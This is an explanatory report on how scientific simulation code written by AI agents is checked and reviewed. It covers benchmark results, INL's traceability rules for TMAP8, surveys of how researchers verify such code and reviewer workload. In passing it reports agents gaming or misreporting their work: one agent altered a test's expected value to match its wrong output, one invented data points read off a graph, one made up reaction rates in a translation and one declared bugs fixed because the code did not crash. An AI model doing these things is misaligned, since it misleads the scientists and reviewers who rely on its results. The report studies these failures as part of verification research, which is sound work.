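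The tasks came from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems. On 15 of them, with two attempts per task, agents with ready-made checks repaired 29 of 30 programs, and agents with only the written rules repaired 26. The groups tied on 11 tasks, agents with the checks did better on three, and agents with the written rules did better on one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of 12 tasks, each group succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts. On five tasks that the team had used while developing the checks, agents with the ready-made checks succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and agents with the written rules succeeded in three.

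The checks flagged only three of the 15 faulty starting programs. The team also planted one fault for each of seven tasks to test the checks. The checks caught all seven, but flagged only one of the seven programs that had failed without a planted fault. A high score on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that the checks catch the mistakes agents actually make.

Agents did better with ready-made checks on three tasks, but on two of these the starting program already passed every check. On one of those two, a molecular dynamics problem, the agents later found the faults with their own Python code. The supplied checks may have helped them work more systematically, but did not reveal the faults at the start.

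### Deterministic code around a simulator

Taverniers and colleagues tested four versions of their system, making 20 attempts with each on two CO₂ storage problems. All four versions applied the same checks. The language model wrote correctly structured input files in 5 of 20 attempts without documentation and examples, and in all 20 with them, but none of those 20 simulations passed every check. Adding code that repaired structural mistakes still produced no simulation that passed every check. All 20 attempts succeeded only when deterministic code also calculated the starting state and the well settings.

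Deterministic code did the calculations that produced good simulations, while the checks rejected bad ones. The perfect score was on two problems that the team had also used to develop the system, so it does not show how well the approach works on unfamiliar problems.

In another test, the team planted seven faults in a valid input file and turned off the input checks. Four faults stopped the simulator and one failed the physics checks on the output, but two went undetected. One of these gave the solid rock a negative density, which the output checks missed because they covered only the fluid's density. The other gave the sealing layer the permeability of the storage layer below it. That value is possible for rock but wrong for a layer meant to keep the gas in, so finding the fault requires comparing the input file with the original request.

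The team tried a language model as an additional checker for that comparison. It found all 12 contradictions they had planted, but it approved only one of 12 valid inputs and referred the other 11 to a human, so the team left it out of the main system.

Physics checks can also miss a purely numerical fault. The team made the initial time step of one simulation 1,000 times longer and switched off a safeguard in the equation solver. The run finished and passed every physics check. Only a comparison with the original run revealed that the results differed by up to 8.57%, above the team's limit of 1%.

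## The case for independent human review and accountability

Tests and physics checks cover only what somebody thought to check. Where a simulation's results affect safety, some developers therefore want a named person who did not write the change to review it, regardless of the test results. The reviewer may notice errors that the checks miss and is accountable for accepting the code, which an agent cannot be.

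In CLAX-PT, Nguyen questioned the factor of 0.27, but he was also directing the agent. Under a rule like this, he would count as the author and someone else would have to review the module.

### The rules for TMAP8

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US nuclear research centre, has worked out this view in detail for TMAP8, an open-source program built on MOOSE that simulates how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that most designs for fusion power plants use as fuel. It seeps into and through the surrounding structure, so designers need to know how much the walls will hold and how much will escape.

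INL develops TMAP8 under NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The standard has around 150 requirements for software, which are strictest where a failure would do the most harm. In its training course for MOOSE developers, INL calls traceability the key to meeting these requirements. For every change, the records must connect the reason, requirement, design and test. An independent reviewer may take advice from anyone but is solely responsible for approving or rejecting the change.

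In May 2026, Bhave, Simon and colleagues at INL proposed rules for applying the standard to agents' work, in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. In these rules, a commit is a saved set of changes.

| Rule | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Each commit states how far AI was involved | Reviewers know what they are looking at |
| Each commit links to a written reason and design | Reviewers can compare the code with its purpose |
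| The repository stores logs of the agent's sessions | Others can trace how a change came about |
| All verification and validation tests run on every change | Authors must fix failing changes before review |
| The person directing the agent counts as the author | Somebody answers for the content |
| Another person reviews the change, and no agent can fill this role | The author cannot approve their own work |

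NQA-1 requires a reviewer other than the author, so it matters who counts as the author. If the agent did, the person directing it could approve the work alone. Agents may also criticise the code, but only to prepare for the human review.

The project keeps its instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md. Agents overlooked some of these instructions in long sessions, so Bhave and colleagues recommend enforcing the essential ones with scripts that run before each commit. They also found that AI-written summaries of the session logs obscured some of the agents' decisions, so a reviewer who reads only the summaries might miss a questionable one.

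### A term missing from the source paper

Bhave and colleagues tried the rules on two new validation cases, which compare TMAP8 with published experiments. In the first, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 implemented a published model of lithium titanate, a ceramic that could produce tritium inside a fusion plant. Neutrons damage the ceramic, and the resulting defects trap tritium. The experimenters had slowly heated damaged samples and measured how fast the tritium came out.

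The equation for the concentration of trapped tritium, C_T, should be:

∂C_T/∂t = α_t C_empty C / N − α_r C_T − k C_T

Here C, C_empty and N are the concentrations of mobile tritium, empty traps and atomic sites in the material. The first term on the right describes tritium entering empty traps, and the second describes tritium escaping from traps. Heat also repairs the defects (annealing), and the last term describes the release of the tritium they held. The agent left out the last term, following an omission in the source paper. As a result, the program overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to annealing.

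Several kinds of automated checks would probably have missed this omission. Another program written from the same paper could leave out the same term. A tritium balance holds with or without the term, because the equation for mobile tritium adds exactly the amount that leaves the traps.

Even the experiment is a weak test of this term. The comparison used scaled release curves, so it tested only their shape. With the published constants, tritium at 700 K escapes from the traps more than 300 times as fast as annealing frees it, so the missing term may have changed the curve very little. Bhave and colleagues do not give the size of the overestimate. Omitting the term would matter more in a material that anneals faster.

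The agent also helped fit eight of the model's constants to the measured curve, which reduced the typical error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Fitting that many constants can partly compensate for a wrong equation.

Bhave and colleagues report that human review and extensive testing found the omission, and that automated checks alone did not. A person thinking about the physics can ask where the tritium goes when its trap disappears, even if the source paper never mentions it. But they do not say whether the developer or the independent reviewer noticed the problem, so their account is better evidence for human review in general than for review by a second person.

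### Measurements that the agent made up

The second case concerned deuterium, a non-radioactive form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. The developer had no published model to copy and used Codex, running ChatGPT 5.4, to help try out competing models over about 70 commits.

The developer also asked the agent to read the measured values off a published graph. The agent captured some of the trends, but it ignored some data points and invented others without expressing any doubt, so somebody then had to read the graph by hand.

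These values were the reference data for the new case, so if nobody had noticed, the test suite would have compared later versions of TMAP8 with partly invented measurements. Written instructions might get an agent to report doubt about such a task, but a reviewer can also check a few points against the original graph.

The trial counted only errors that people found, so it cannot show how many they missed. The reviewer also needs only modest independence and may be a close colleague. For example, Yang submitted the first case and Simon merged it into TMAP8, and both are among the framework's authors.

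### How researchers usually check AI-written code

Most researchers who use AI do not describe anything like INL's procedure. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025, nearly all by researchers in the United States. Each account described one programming task, how the researcher used an AI tool for it, and how they judged the result. The team could classify 506 of the accounts, and many mentioned more than one check:

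| Check | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Researchers who used AI for mathematical and scientific computing, which includes simulations, were more careful than these totals suggest. Of their 59 accounts, 34 described more than one kind of check, and only seven described running the code as the sole check.

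The researchers also rated their confidence in their own evaluation. Their confidence was unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05), but it was higher among those who trusted the tool more (0.33) and those who felt more able to do the task themselves (0.30). A researcher's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the code is well checked, which is a good reason to ask for a record of the checks.

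The shares are minimums, because people may not have mentioned everything they did. Most respondents used ChatGPT and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool, so the survey provides little evidence about agents that run and test code themselves. O'Brien and colleagues also note that light checking can be reasonable, since someone who asks for different colours in a chart only needs to look at the chart.

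### More code than people can review

Independent review already took a lot of reviewers' time before AI coding agents were in use. MOOSE's *Reviewing Pull Requests*, a guide for the people who check proposed changes (pull requests), notes that they often do so "at the expense of their own research".

Agents add to this load by speeding up development. Bhave and colleagues report that a developer who knew little about the specific physical model completed a validation case in about six hours with an agent, while a comparable case had taken an experienced contributor four to five days. The comparison was not controlled, but at those rates, a reviewer who needs six hours for a careful review could previously keep up with five or six developers and can now keep up with one. That developer may also understand the change less well, which leaves more for the reviewer to work out.

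Maintainers of scientific libraries describe the same pressure. A contributor to Scientific Python's *Community considerations around AI* writes that AI contributions arrive at a "staggering pace" while reviews still need careful human attention. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggested that first-time contributors to SciPy, a widely used Python library, be required to write their own code. He argued that when a newcomer passes review comments on to an agent, the reviewer is just prompting the model indirectly. Another participant replied that the rule would put off people who fix one real problem and move on.

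In *AI slope reaching our projects*, Rouault (2026) complains about excessive tests and comments in AI contributions to mapping software. He leans towards a ban but doubts that anyone could enforce it, because he expects many contributors to lie about using AI.

Disclosure rules have the same weakness, because a script like INL's can check that a commit contains a statement about AI, but not that the statement is true. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of general open-source projects had flagged as low-quality AI work. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them. Careful contributors may disclose it more often, since the sample contains only work that maintainers disliked.

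Chris Rackauckas maintains more than 200 repositories of Julia software. In *The use of Claude Code in SciML repos*, a 2025 forum post, he reports running 32 agent processes on one server. They did well on tedious jobs such as tidying up imports, and he checked the resulting pull requests by hand.

They did much worse when he asked for translations of five standard test problems from Fortran. In an atmospheric chemistry problem with 66 chemical species, Claude stopped translating after the eleventh equation and made up generic loss rates for the rest. Of the five translations, two never came close to the original problem, two had wrong mathematics, and one was usable after he rewrote part of it. Comments in the chemistry code called the invented part simplified, so anyone who read the code could see the problem, but someone who only ran it might not.

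Rackauckas also asked Claude to find old reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Some of the reports concerned code that gave a wrong result without crashing. Claude ran such code, got the same wrong result, and counted the bug as fixed because the code had not crashed.

Agents have since ported whole climate models, so these failures are weak evidence of what they can do now. But there is now more to review. By February 2026, Rackauckas had a bot opening tens to hundreds of pull requests a day, many of them successful. Reviewing 100 of them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. He considered many of the agent-written submissions from students "bot spam".

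The volume of agents' changes would matter less if they needed little correction. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular repositories needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones. But follow-up work is a poor measure of silent errors, because people don't correct errors they haven't noticed.

NQA-1's graded approach is a partial answer because it reserves the strictest review for software whose failure would do the most harm. Under MOOSE's guide, reviewers can also ask an author to split up a complicated change. A limit on unreviewed work, like the one Dhruv and colleagues set, keeps an agent from getting too far ahead of its reviewers.

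### Errors that reviewers miss

A reviewer with enough time can still miss a plausible error. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Several reviewers had missed each one, although a reference is much easier to check than a numerical method.

Scientific peer reviewers may not look at the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer found an apparent error in a paper's code that would undermine the paper's core data, and the scientist assessing the review commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code. This example doesn't measure how often people miss numerical errors when they are assigned to review code.

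AI reviewers can catch many errors, which challenges INL's decision not to count them. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects, including a flipped sign and a mix-up of degrees and radians. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of them, but without the AI review, most reached a commit. The chosen reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, also rejected 40 of 69 defect-free changes, and a person would have to sort out those false alarms. The test may also favour the AI reviewer, because 11 of the planted errors came from objections it had raised in earlier work.

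Results elsewhere are less consistent. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of planted errors, depending on how much they had to know about conventions not shown in the code. Legacy simulation codes have many such conventions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches in one setting, although it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person who reads such a review can still reject the patch, so AI reviews can be useful even when their verdicts are wrong.

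Better detection would not determine who is accountable for the decision. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over most code inspection, but that humans should still approve high-risk changes and regulated code. Its disagreement with INL is therefore mainly about software whose errors would do less harm.

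## How often agents' repairs pass visible tests and fail hidden ones

The more often an agent's code looks finished but is wrong, the more checking it needs. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in production simulation codes. The closest measurements come from benchmarks that check an agent's repairs with tests the agent has never seen.

### Public and private tests

A repository benchmark gives an agent an old version of a real project that has a known fault or lacks some feature. The agent reads a description of the problem, edits the code and submits a patch. The benchmark then runs two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code, so a failure means the patch broke something. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026)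 uses the usual rule, which counts a task as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes.

Some benchmarks also hide some of their tests. The agent can run the public tests repeatedly, but it cannot access the private tests before submitting its patch. For example, the heated-rod program with the false factor of 10 would pass a public test on the original grid but fail a private test on a finer one.

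A patch that passes the public tests but fails a private one is the closest measured proxy for a silent error, because a developer who accepted it would see only passing tests. The proxy is imperfect because a private test can also fail in ways that aren't silent, such as when the program crashes or prints an error message.

### SWE-bench Science

The broadest results of this kind come from *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), which collected 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 scientific fields. Chemistry and materials science are the most represented. The projects average about 80,600 lines of code, and the reference repairs add 118 lines on average. The team removed each project's version history so that agents could not look up the real fix.

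In 52 tasks, the agent repairs a known bug. In another 49, it gets only a description of a suspicious result and must find the cause, and in 18 it must connect several modules into a working whole. The private tests vary conditions such as data size, boundary conditions and input order, and also check for hard-coded answers.

Several tasks depend on units or physical conventions. Satpy, a library for satellite images, corrects the position of high clouds, which appear displaced because the satellite sees them at an angle. The repair has to stop this correction code from mixing metres and kilometres. A geostationary satellite orbits at about 35,786 km, and a program that read this number as metres would place the satellite less than 36 km above the ground. A task from suspect, a library for magnetic resonance spectroscopy, depends on the sign of a frequency drift.

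These are the scores from August 2026. A task counts as fully solved only if every private test passes:

| Model | Public tests | Private tests | Tasks fully solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
| Nex N2 | 93.3% | 61.9% | 24.4% |
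| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 98.3% | 61.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Every public score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that agents either passed or failed the public part of each task, with no partial credit. If so, Claude Opus 5 passed the public tests on 115 tasks but fully solved only 57. At least 58 of those 115 patches, about half, therefore failed a private test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 69 of the 117 patches that passed the public tests failed a private one.

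Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-397B have the same public score, but they were the strongest and weakest agents on these tasks. Claude fully solved 57 and Qwen fully solved 17.

### Why the repairs failed

Xu and colleagues examined the failed attempts and sorted them into four mechanisms:

| What went wrong | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The repair used a wrong or incomplete scientific idea | 24 | 18 | 177 |
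| It treated the visible symptom and not the cause | 2 | 13 | 98 |
| It corrected one part of the system and left others inconsistent | 21 | 21 | 211 |
| It worked for the observed case but not for related ones | 11 | 19 | 153 |

Four more of Claude's attempts failed because they did not run or finish as intended. Sorting failures into these categories takes judgement, and the distinction between the last two rows may be unclear. DeepSeek-V4-flash has 48 failures in the third row and 6 in the fourth, while the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 19 and 23.

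Wrong science accounts for 28% of the failures and incomplete repairs for 33%. An agent may understand the physics and convert units correctly in one module, yet miss another module that uses the same quantity. A test that runs both modules together could catch this mistake, but a scientist's explanation would not necessarily prevent it.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether more scientific information helps. On 91 tasks, they could remove equations, expected properties, diagnoses and suggested repair strategies without making the task unclear. They ran two models with and without this material:

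| Model, August 2026 | Fully solved without the information | With it | Solved only without it | Solved only with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.3% | 31.9% | 12 tasks | 8 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 16.5% | 23.1% | 3 tasks | 9 tasks |

So few tasks switched between passing and failing that chance could explain either result. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a strong agent mainly needs more background reading. Xu and colleagues suggest that the material can supply a missing constraint but can also keep an agent focused on the wrong explanation. The CLAX-PT agent, by contrast, got unstuck when someone who had watched it fail told it a single fact about the physics.

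### Old bugs and new damage

In many of the failed tasks, the fault was there before the agent started and the agent removed only part of it, so these scores do not show that half of agents' edits introduce errors. The program may be no worse than before, but its users may now trust it more because they think it is fixed.

The share of previously passing private tests that still passed after the repair is better evidence of whether agents caused new damage. It averaged 97.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agents broke far less than they left unrepaired. But these averages may be inflated, because a task with no previously passing private tests counts as 100%. If half the tasks had none, Claude's patches would have broken about 5% of the previously passing private tests in the other half.

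The size of the gap between public and private scores also depends on how the team built the benchmark. They screened out overly simple fixes and kept the public description coarse so that agents would have to find the general principle. Developers would see more of the failures in a project with a thorough test suite, and might see fewer in a legacy code with three example runs and no unit tests.

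Many of the tasks also have little to do with simulation. They include reading file formats, handling medical images and counting overlaps between genes.

### AInsteinBench and the limits of hidden tests

*AInsteinBench*, from December 2025, is closer to simulation work. It draws its 244 tasks from six production codes for quantum chemistry, quantum computing, molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics, relativity and the handling of molecular structures. Most tasks are based on bug fixes that maintainers had merged. In others, the agent has to recreate a source file deleted from the Einstein Toolkit, which simulates black holes and other systems with strong gravity. Test simulations then compare the new code's output with stored results.

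In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 44.0% of the tasks in AInsteinBench, Gemini 3 Pro 42.8% and GPT-4o 7.0%. Claude's share fell from 59.3% on easy tasks to 30.2% on hard ones. ByteDance, which created the benchmark, introduced a newer model, Seed2.0 Pro, in February 2026 (*Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, 2026). The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 47.7% for Seed2.0 Pro and 41.3% for GPT-5.2. None of these scores separates visible from hidden tests, so AInsteinBench does not provide a second estimate of the gap between them.

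It does describe individual failures in detail. In one Einstein Toolkit task, the code had to set up two black holes joined by a wormhole. This requires a factor ψ that describes how much space is stretched at each point:

ψ = Σ 1/|sinh(μn)| · 1/√(x² + y² + (z + coth(μn))²), over all whole numbers n

The term for n = 0 approaches 1, although it looks undefined. The model left out this term and dropped the absolute value. As a result, the terms for n and −n in the plane z = 0 have the same size and opposite signs, so they cancel and ψ is 0, when it should be greater than 1 everywhere. Lengths are proportional to ψ², so the faulty code makes every distance in that plane zero. The rest of the program was correct, and changing two lines made the output match the stored results.

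In a molecular dynamics task, the agent had to choose a repeating box large enough to keep a molecule away from its own copies. It measured the molecule only along the three coordinate axes. A rod-shaped molecule 6 nm long lying diagonally extends only about 3.5 nm along each axis, so the box could be too small. A simulation in such a box would run normally while the molecule interacted with its own copies.

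The tests caught both of these errors but missed one in RDKit, a chemistry library that builds three-dimensional models of molecules. RDKit should reject molecules with impossible geometry, but it was also rejecting some valid ones. The maintainers loosened a limit only for atoms in small fused rings. A language model loosened it for every molecule, from 0.50 to 0.20, so RDKit accepted impossible ones. The model's patch passed because none of the tests contained an impossible molecule.

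Tests can also reject patches that give correct results. One patch for PySCF, a quantum chemistry code, made a failing calculation for an oxygen atom reach the correct energy to at least nine decimal places. The calculation took about 16 iterations and the test allowed nine, so the benchmark counted the patch as a failure. The share of patches that fail hidden tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how many are wrong. Mistakes like the RDKit one are more worrying here, because even the benchmark doesn't detect them.

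### Changes that maintainers accepted

Benchmark tasks are artificial, and a maintainer might have rejected many of the failed patches. For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 agent-written speed-ups that open-source projects had already merged. Eighteen delivered the promised gain by the study's criterion. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover.

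This is probably the closest figure to a rate from real use, but it comes from general software. With only 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 66%. A change in behaviour may also be harmless or intended. Still, agents will often be asked to speed up simulation code, and this finding suggests that a merge is weak evidence that such an edit did not change the simulation's results.

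### The missing measurement

None of this work compares how many new numerical errors agents and human programmers introduce per edit to a production simulation code, and the four views depend on that comparison. Yang's figure of 42% silently wrong results without the Judge Agent is for newly written programs. Hatton and Roberts measured disagreement between finished packages written by people, not errors per change.

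Qi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chen and Shang, who found that 19.6% of changes to the data-processing system Hadoop and 67.4% of changes to the programming library RxJava made something significantly slower. Humans evidently can introduce slowdowns often, and how often can differ a lot between projects, so a study of agents would be hard to interpret without a human baseline.

A study of numerical errors could use recent changes to several simulation codes that are still under development. These would be the kinds of changes that agents now make, such as translations, speed-ups and bug fixes, and should be newer than the agents' training data so that the data doesn't contain the answers. An agent and a developer who knows the code would each make the same change from the same starting version, with the same description and tests. Using old merged changes as the human baseline would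 take less work, but reviewers have already corrected those, so the fair comparison is with the version a developer first submitted.

The study would count only edits that compile, run and pass the project's own tests, because the others fail visibly. The researchers would then run the program before and after each edit on inputs that neither the person nor the agent writing the edits had seen, including finer grids, other processor counts and runs of production length. The maintainers would have to set tolerances for differences in the output in advance. Experts who did not know whether a person or an agent had written the edit would trace every difference above the tolerance and decide whether it was intended, harmless or a new error. Planting some known faults among the edits would show how many errors this procedure misses.

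The study would need to be large. If an agent made 100 edits with no silent errors, its true error rate could still be about 3%. To distinguish reliably between a human rate of 5% and an agent rate of 10%, the researchers would need about 430 edits from each group. For rates of 2% and 4%, they would need more than 1,100 from each. They could start with codes whose test runs take minutes, since a thousand pairs of multi-year ocean simulations would use an enormous amount of computing time.

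## Whether agents can catch their own numerical errors

Self-verification means the checks that an agent runs on its own code before submitting it. Many legacy codes have few tests, so the tests an agent writes may be the only ones its edit has to pass. If these checks miss many numerical errors, a scientist learns little from a report that all tests passed.

The most direct evidence comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, which Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune published in November 2026. It covers the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, vibrate and break. The method divides a structure into small elements, approximates the movement inside each one with a simple formula, and combines the elements into one system of equations.

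### Writing code and writing tests

The study has 17 tasks covering 11 problems, because some tasks repeat a problem with fewer ready-made helper functions. The problems include the bending of thin plates, the permanent deformation of metal and the vibration of solid bodies. Each task describes in detail a Python function for the model to write. The evaluation runs this function on fixed inputs and compares the results with those of a reference implementation.

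Fifteen models attempted every task five times without running any code. In a separate track, the same models wrote tests from the task descriptions. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected all the faulty versions that the team had assigned to it. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
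| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

A model's skill at writing solvers is poor evidence that it can test them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs but ranked eighth at writing tests, where GPT-6 Astra ranked first. On the two plate-bending tasks that supplied helper functions, Fable's programs were correct in all ten attempts, but none of its tests succeeded.

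### One success in three, or three in three

Six of the models then worked as agents in two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, limits and rules for submission. SimpleAgent, which the team wrote for the study, lets an agent only run Python and submit, and it accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands is a general-purpose harness that also lets agents keep files, use a command line and browse the web.

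Hamdi and colleagues report two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ estimates the chance that all three do. For a task with c successes in five trials, they are:

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n, so C(5, 3) is 10. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five trials, a success rate of 60%. Any group of three trials must include a success, because only two trials failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

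Pass³ matters more for silent errors. A high Pass@3 means that three attempts will probably include a correct program, but it doesn't help anyone work out which one it is. Each cell below gives Pass@3 followed by Pass³:

| Model | Without running code | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% / 65.9% | 96.5% / 77.1% | 91.2% / 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% / 52.4% | 85.3% / 64.1% | 88.2% / 72.4% |
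| Kimi K3 | 81.8% / 42.9% | 85.3% / 57.1% | 72.9% / 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% / 42.9% | 78.2% / 41.2% | 71.2% / 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% / 38.8% | 80.6% / 38.2% | 76.5% / 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% / 14.1% | 80.0% / 53.5% | 67.6% / 27.1% |

Running code helped DeepSeek V4 Flash most. GPT-5.6 Luna found a correct solution more often but was no more consistent. Some of OpenHands's low scores reflect token and time limits, which ended 83 of its 510 trials but only nine of SimpleAgent's.

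Agents submitted 926 programs in the remaining trials, and 249 (27%) were wrong. The share was about 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the errors

The agents had checked their work in some way before each of the 249 wrong submissions. To find out what went wrong, three language models assigned each submission to one or more of six categories, and GPT-6 Astra settled the 145 cases where their labels differed.

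| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh |
| The checks were too general to confirm the numbers | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, and its program failed on the same distorted mesh |
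| The tests shared an error or unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both its program and its expected results |
| The agent adjusted the test or its interpretation, not the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's last change made the accumulated permanent strain negative |
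| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would pass |

An invented fault shows why a cube is a poor test. A finite element program uses a matrix J to convert distances in a standard element into distances in the real one. In two dimensions, J might look like this:

| | First row of J | Second row of J |
| --- | --- | --- |
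| Square element | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Slanted element | 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.5 |

Suppose the program swaps the rows and columns of J by mistake. The square's matrix stays the same, so every test on squares passes. The slanted element's matrix changes, and the program calculates the wrong strains.

General checks could miss this fault even on a slanted element. One such check is whether the stiffness matrix K, which relates forces to displacements, is symmetric:

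K = ∫ Bᵀ D B dV

B contains the formulas for strain, and D describes the material. The stiffness matrix K is symmetric whenever D is, even if B is wrong. The swap also leaves the determinant of the Jacobian J unchanged. An agent could therefore run several sensible checks, all of which pass, and still have no evidence that the strains are correct.

Errors shared by an agent's program and its tests are harder to fix because adding more tests doesn't help. For example, engineers may describe how a metal hardens as it deforms permanently by the slope of stress against either permanent strain or total strain. If the metal's elastic stiffness is 200 and the first slope is 50, the second is 200 × 50 / (200 + 50) = 40. An agent that uses 50 as the second slope in both its program and its test gets perfect agreement, but the stress rises 25% too fast.

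The categories describe only wrong submissions. Agents may well have tested many of the correct ones just as thinly, so the shares do not show how much testing more cases reduces the risk of an error. The judges also had the reference implementation and knew each program was wrong, which makes gaps in the tests easier to see.

### How much a passing test is worth

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured self-verification more directly. They replayed runs by ten agents on general command-line tasks, stopping each run at the first complete solution. They then scored that solution with the official test to compare the result with the agent's own verdict.

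The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time. But only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

Passing an agent's own tests is weaker evidence that a solution is correct on jobs the agent finds harder, because fewer of its solutions are correct to begin with. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are correct. At the detection rates that Luo and colleagues measured, about 27 of the correct solutions would pass, but so would about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only about half of the passing solutions would be correct. If 90 of 100 solutions were correct, about 81 correct ones and four wrong ones would pass, and 95% of the passing solutions would be correct.

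Asking agents to write more tests may not help much. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. Out of 500 software issues, the number each model solved changed by at most 13, which could be due to chance. The test files that agents did write contained more statements that printed values than statements that checked a condition.

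Agents do better at writing tests that detect changes to a working program. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) measured the share of small, deliberate faults that tests caught. Claude's tests caught 75%, human-written tests 57% and Codex's 55%. Such tests can protect legacy code if the agent writes them before editing, but they also accept any errors already in the code as correct behavior.

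### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two agents, a coder and a tester, that have separate conversations. The coder writes the program and can run it. The tester gets the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it can run but not read. It writes its own tests, reruns them on every new version and sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can approve a submission.

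In one trial, Fable 5.1 wrote a program to simulate a rubber-like material, and its results matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about 10⁻¹¹. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Four still failed after Fable corrected one formula. Astra then ran a general check, shifting the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have shifted equally, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, which the check happened to expose. Fable's third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the study's own evaluation.

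The pairs were more consistent than any single agent in the study:

| | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, SimpleAgent | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, OpenHands | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Fable alone, without running code | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Astra alone, without running code | 93.5% | 68.8% |

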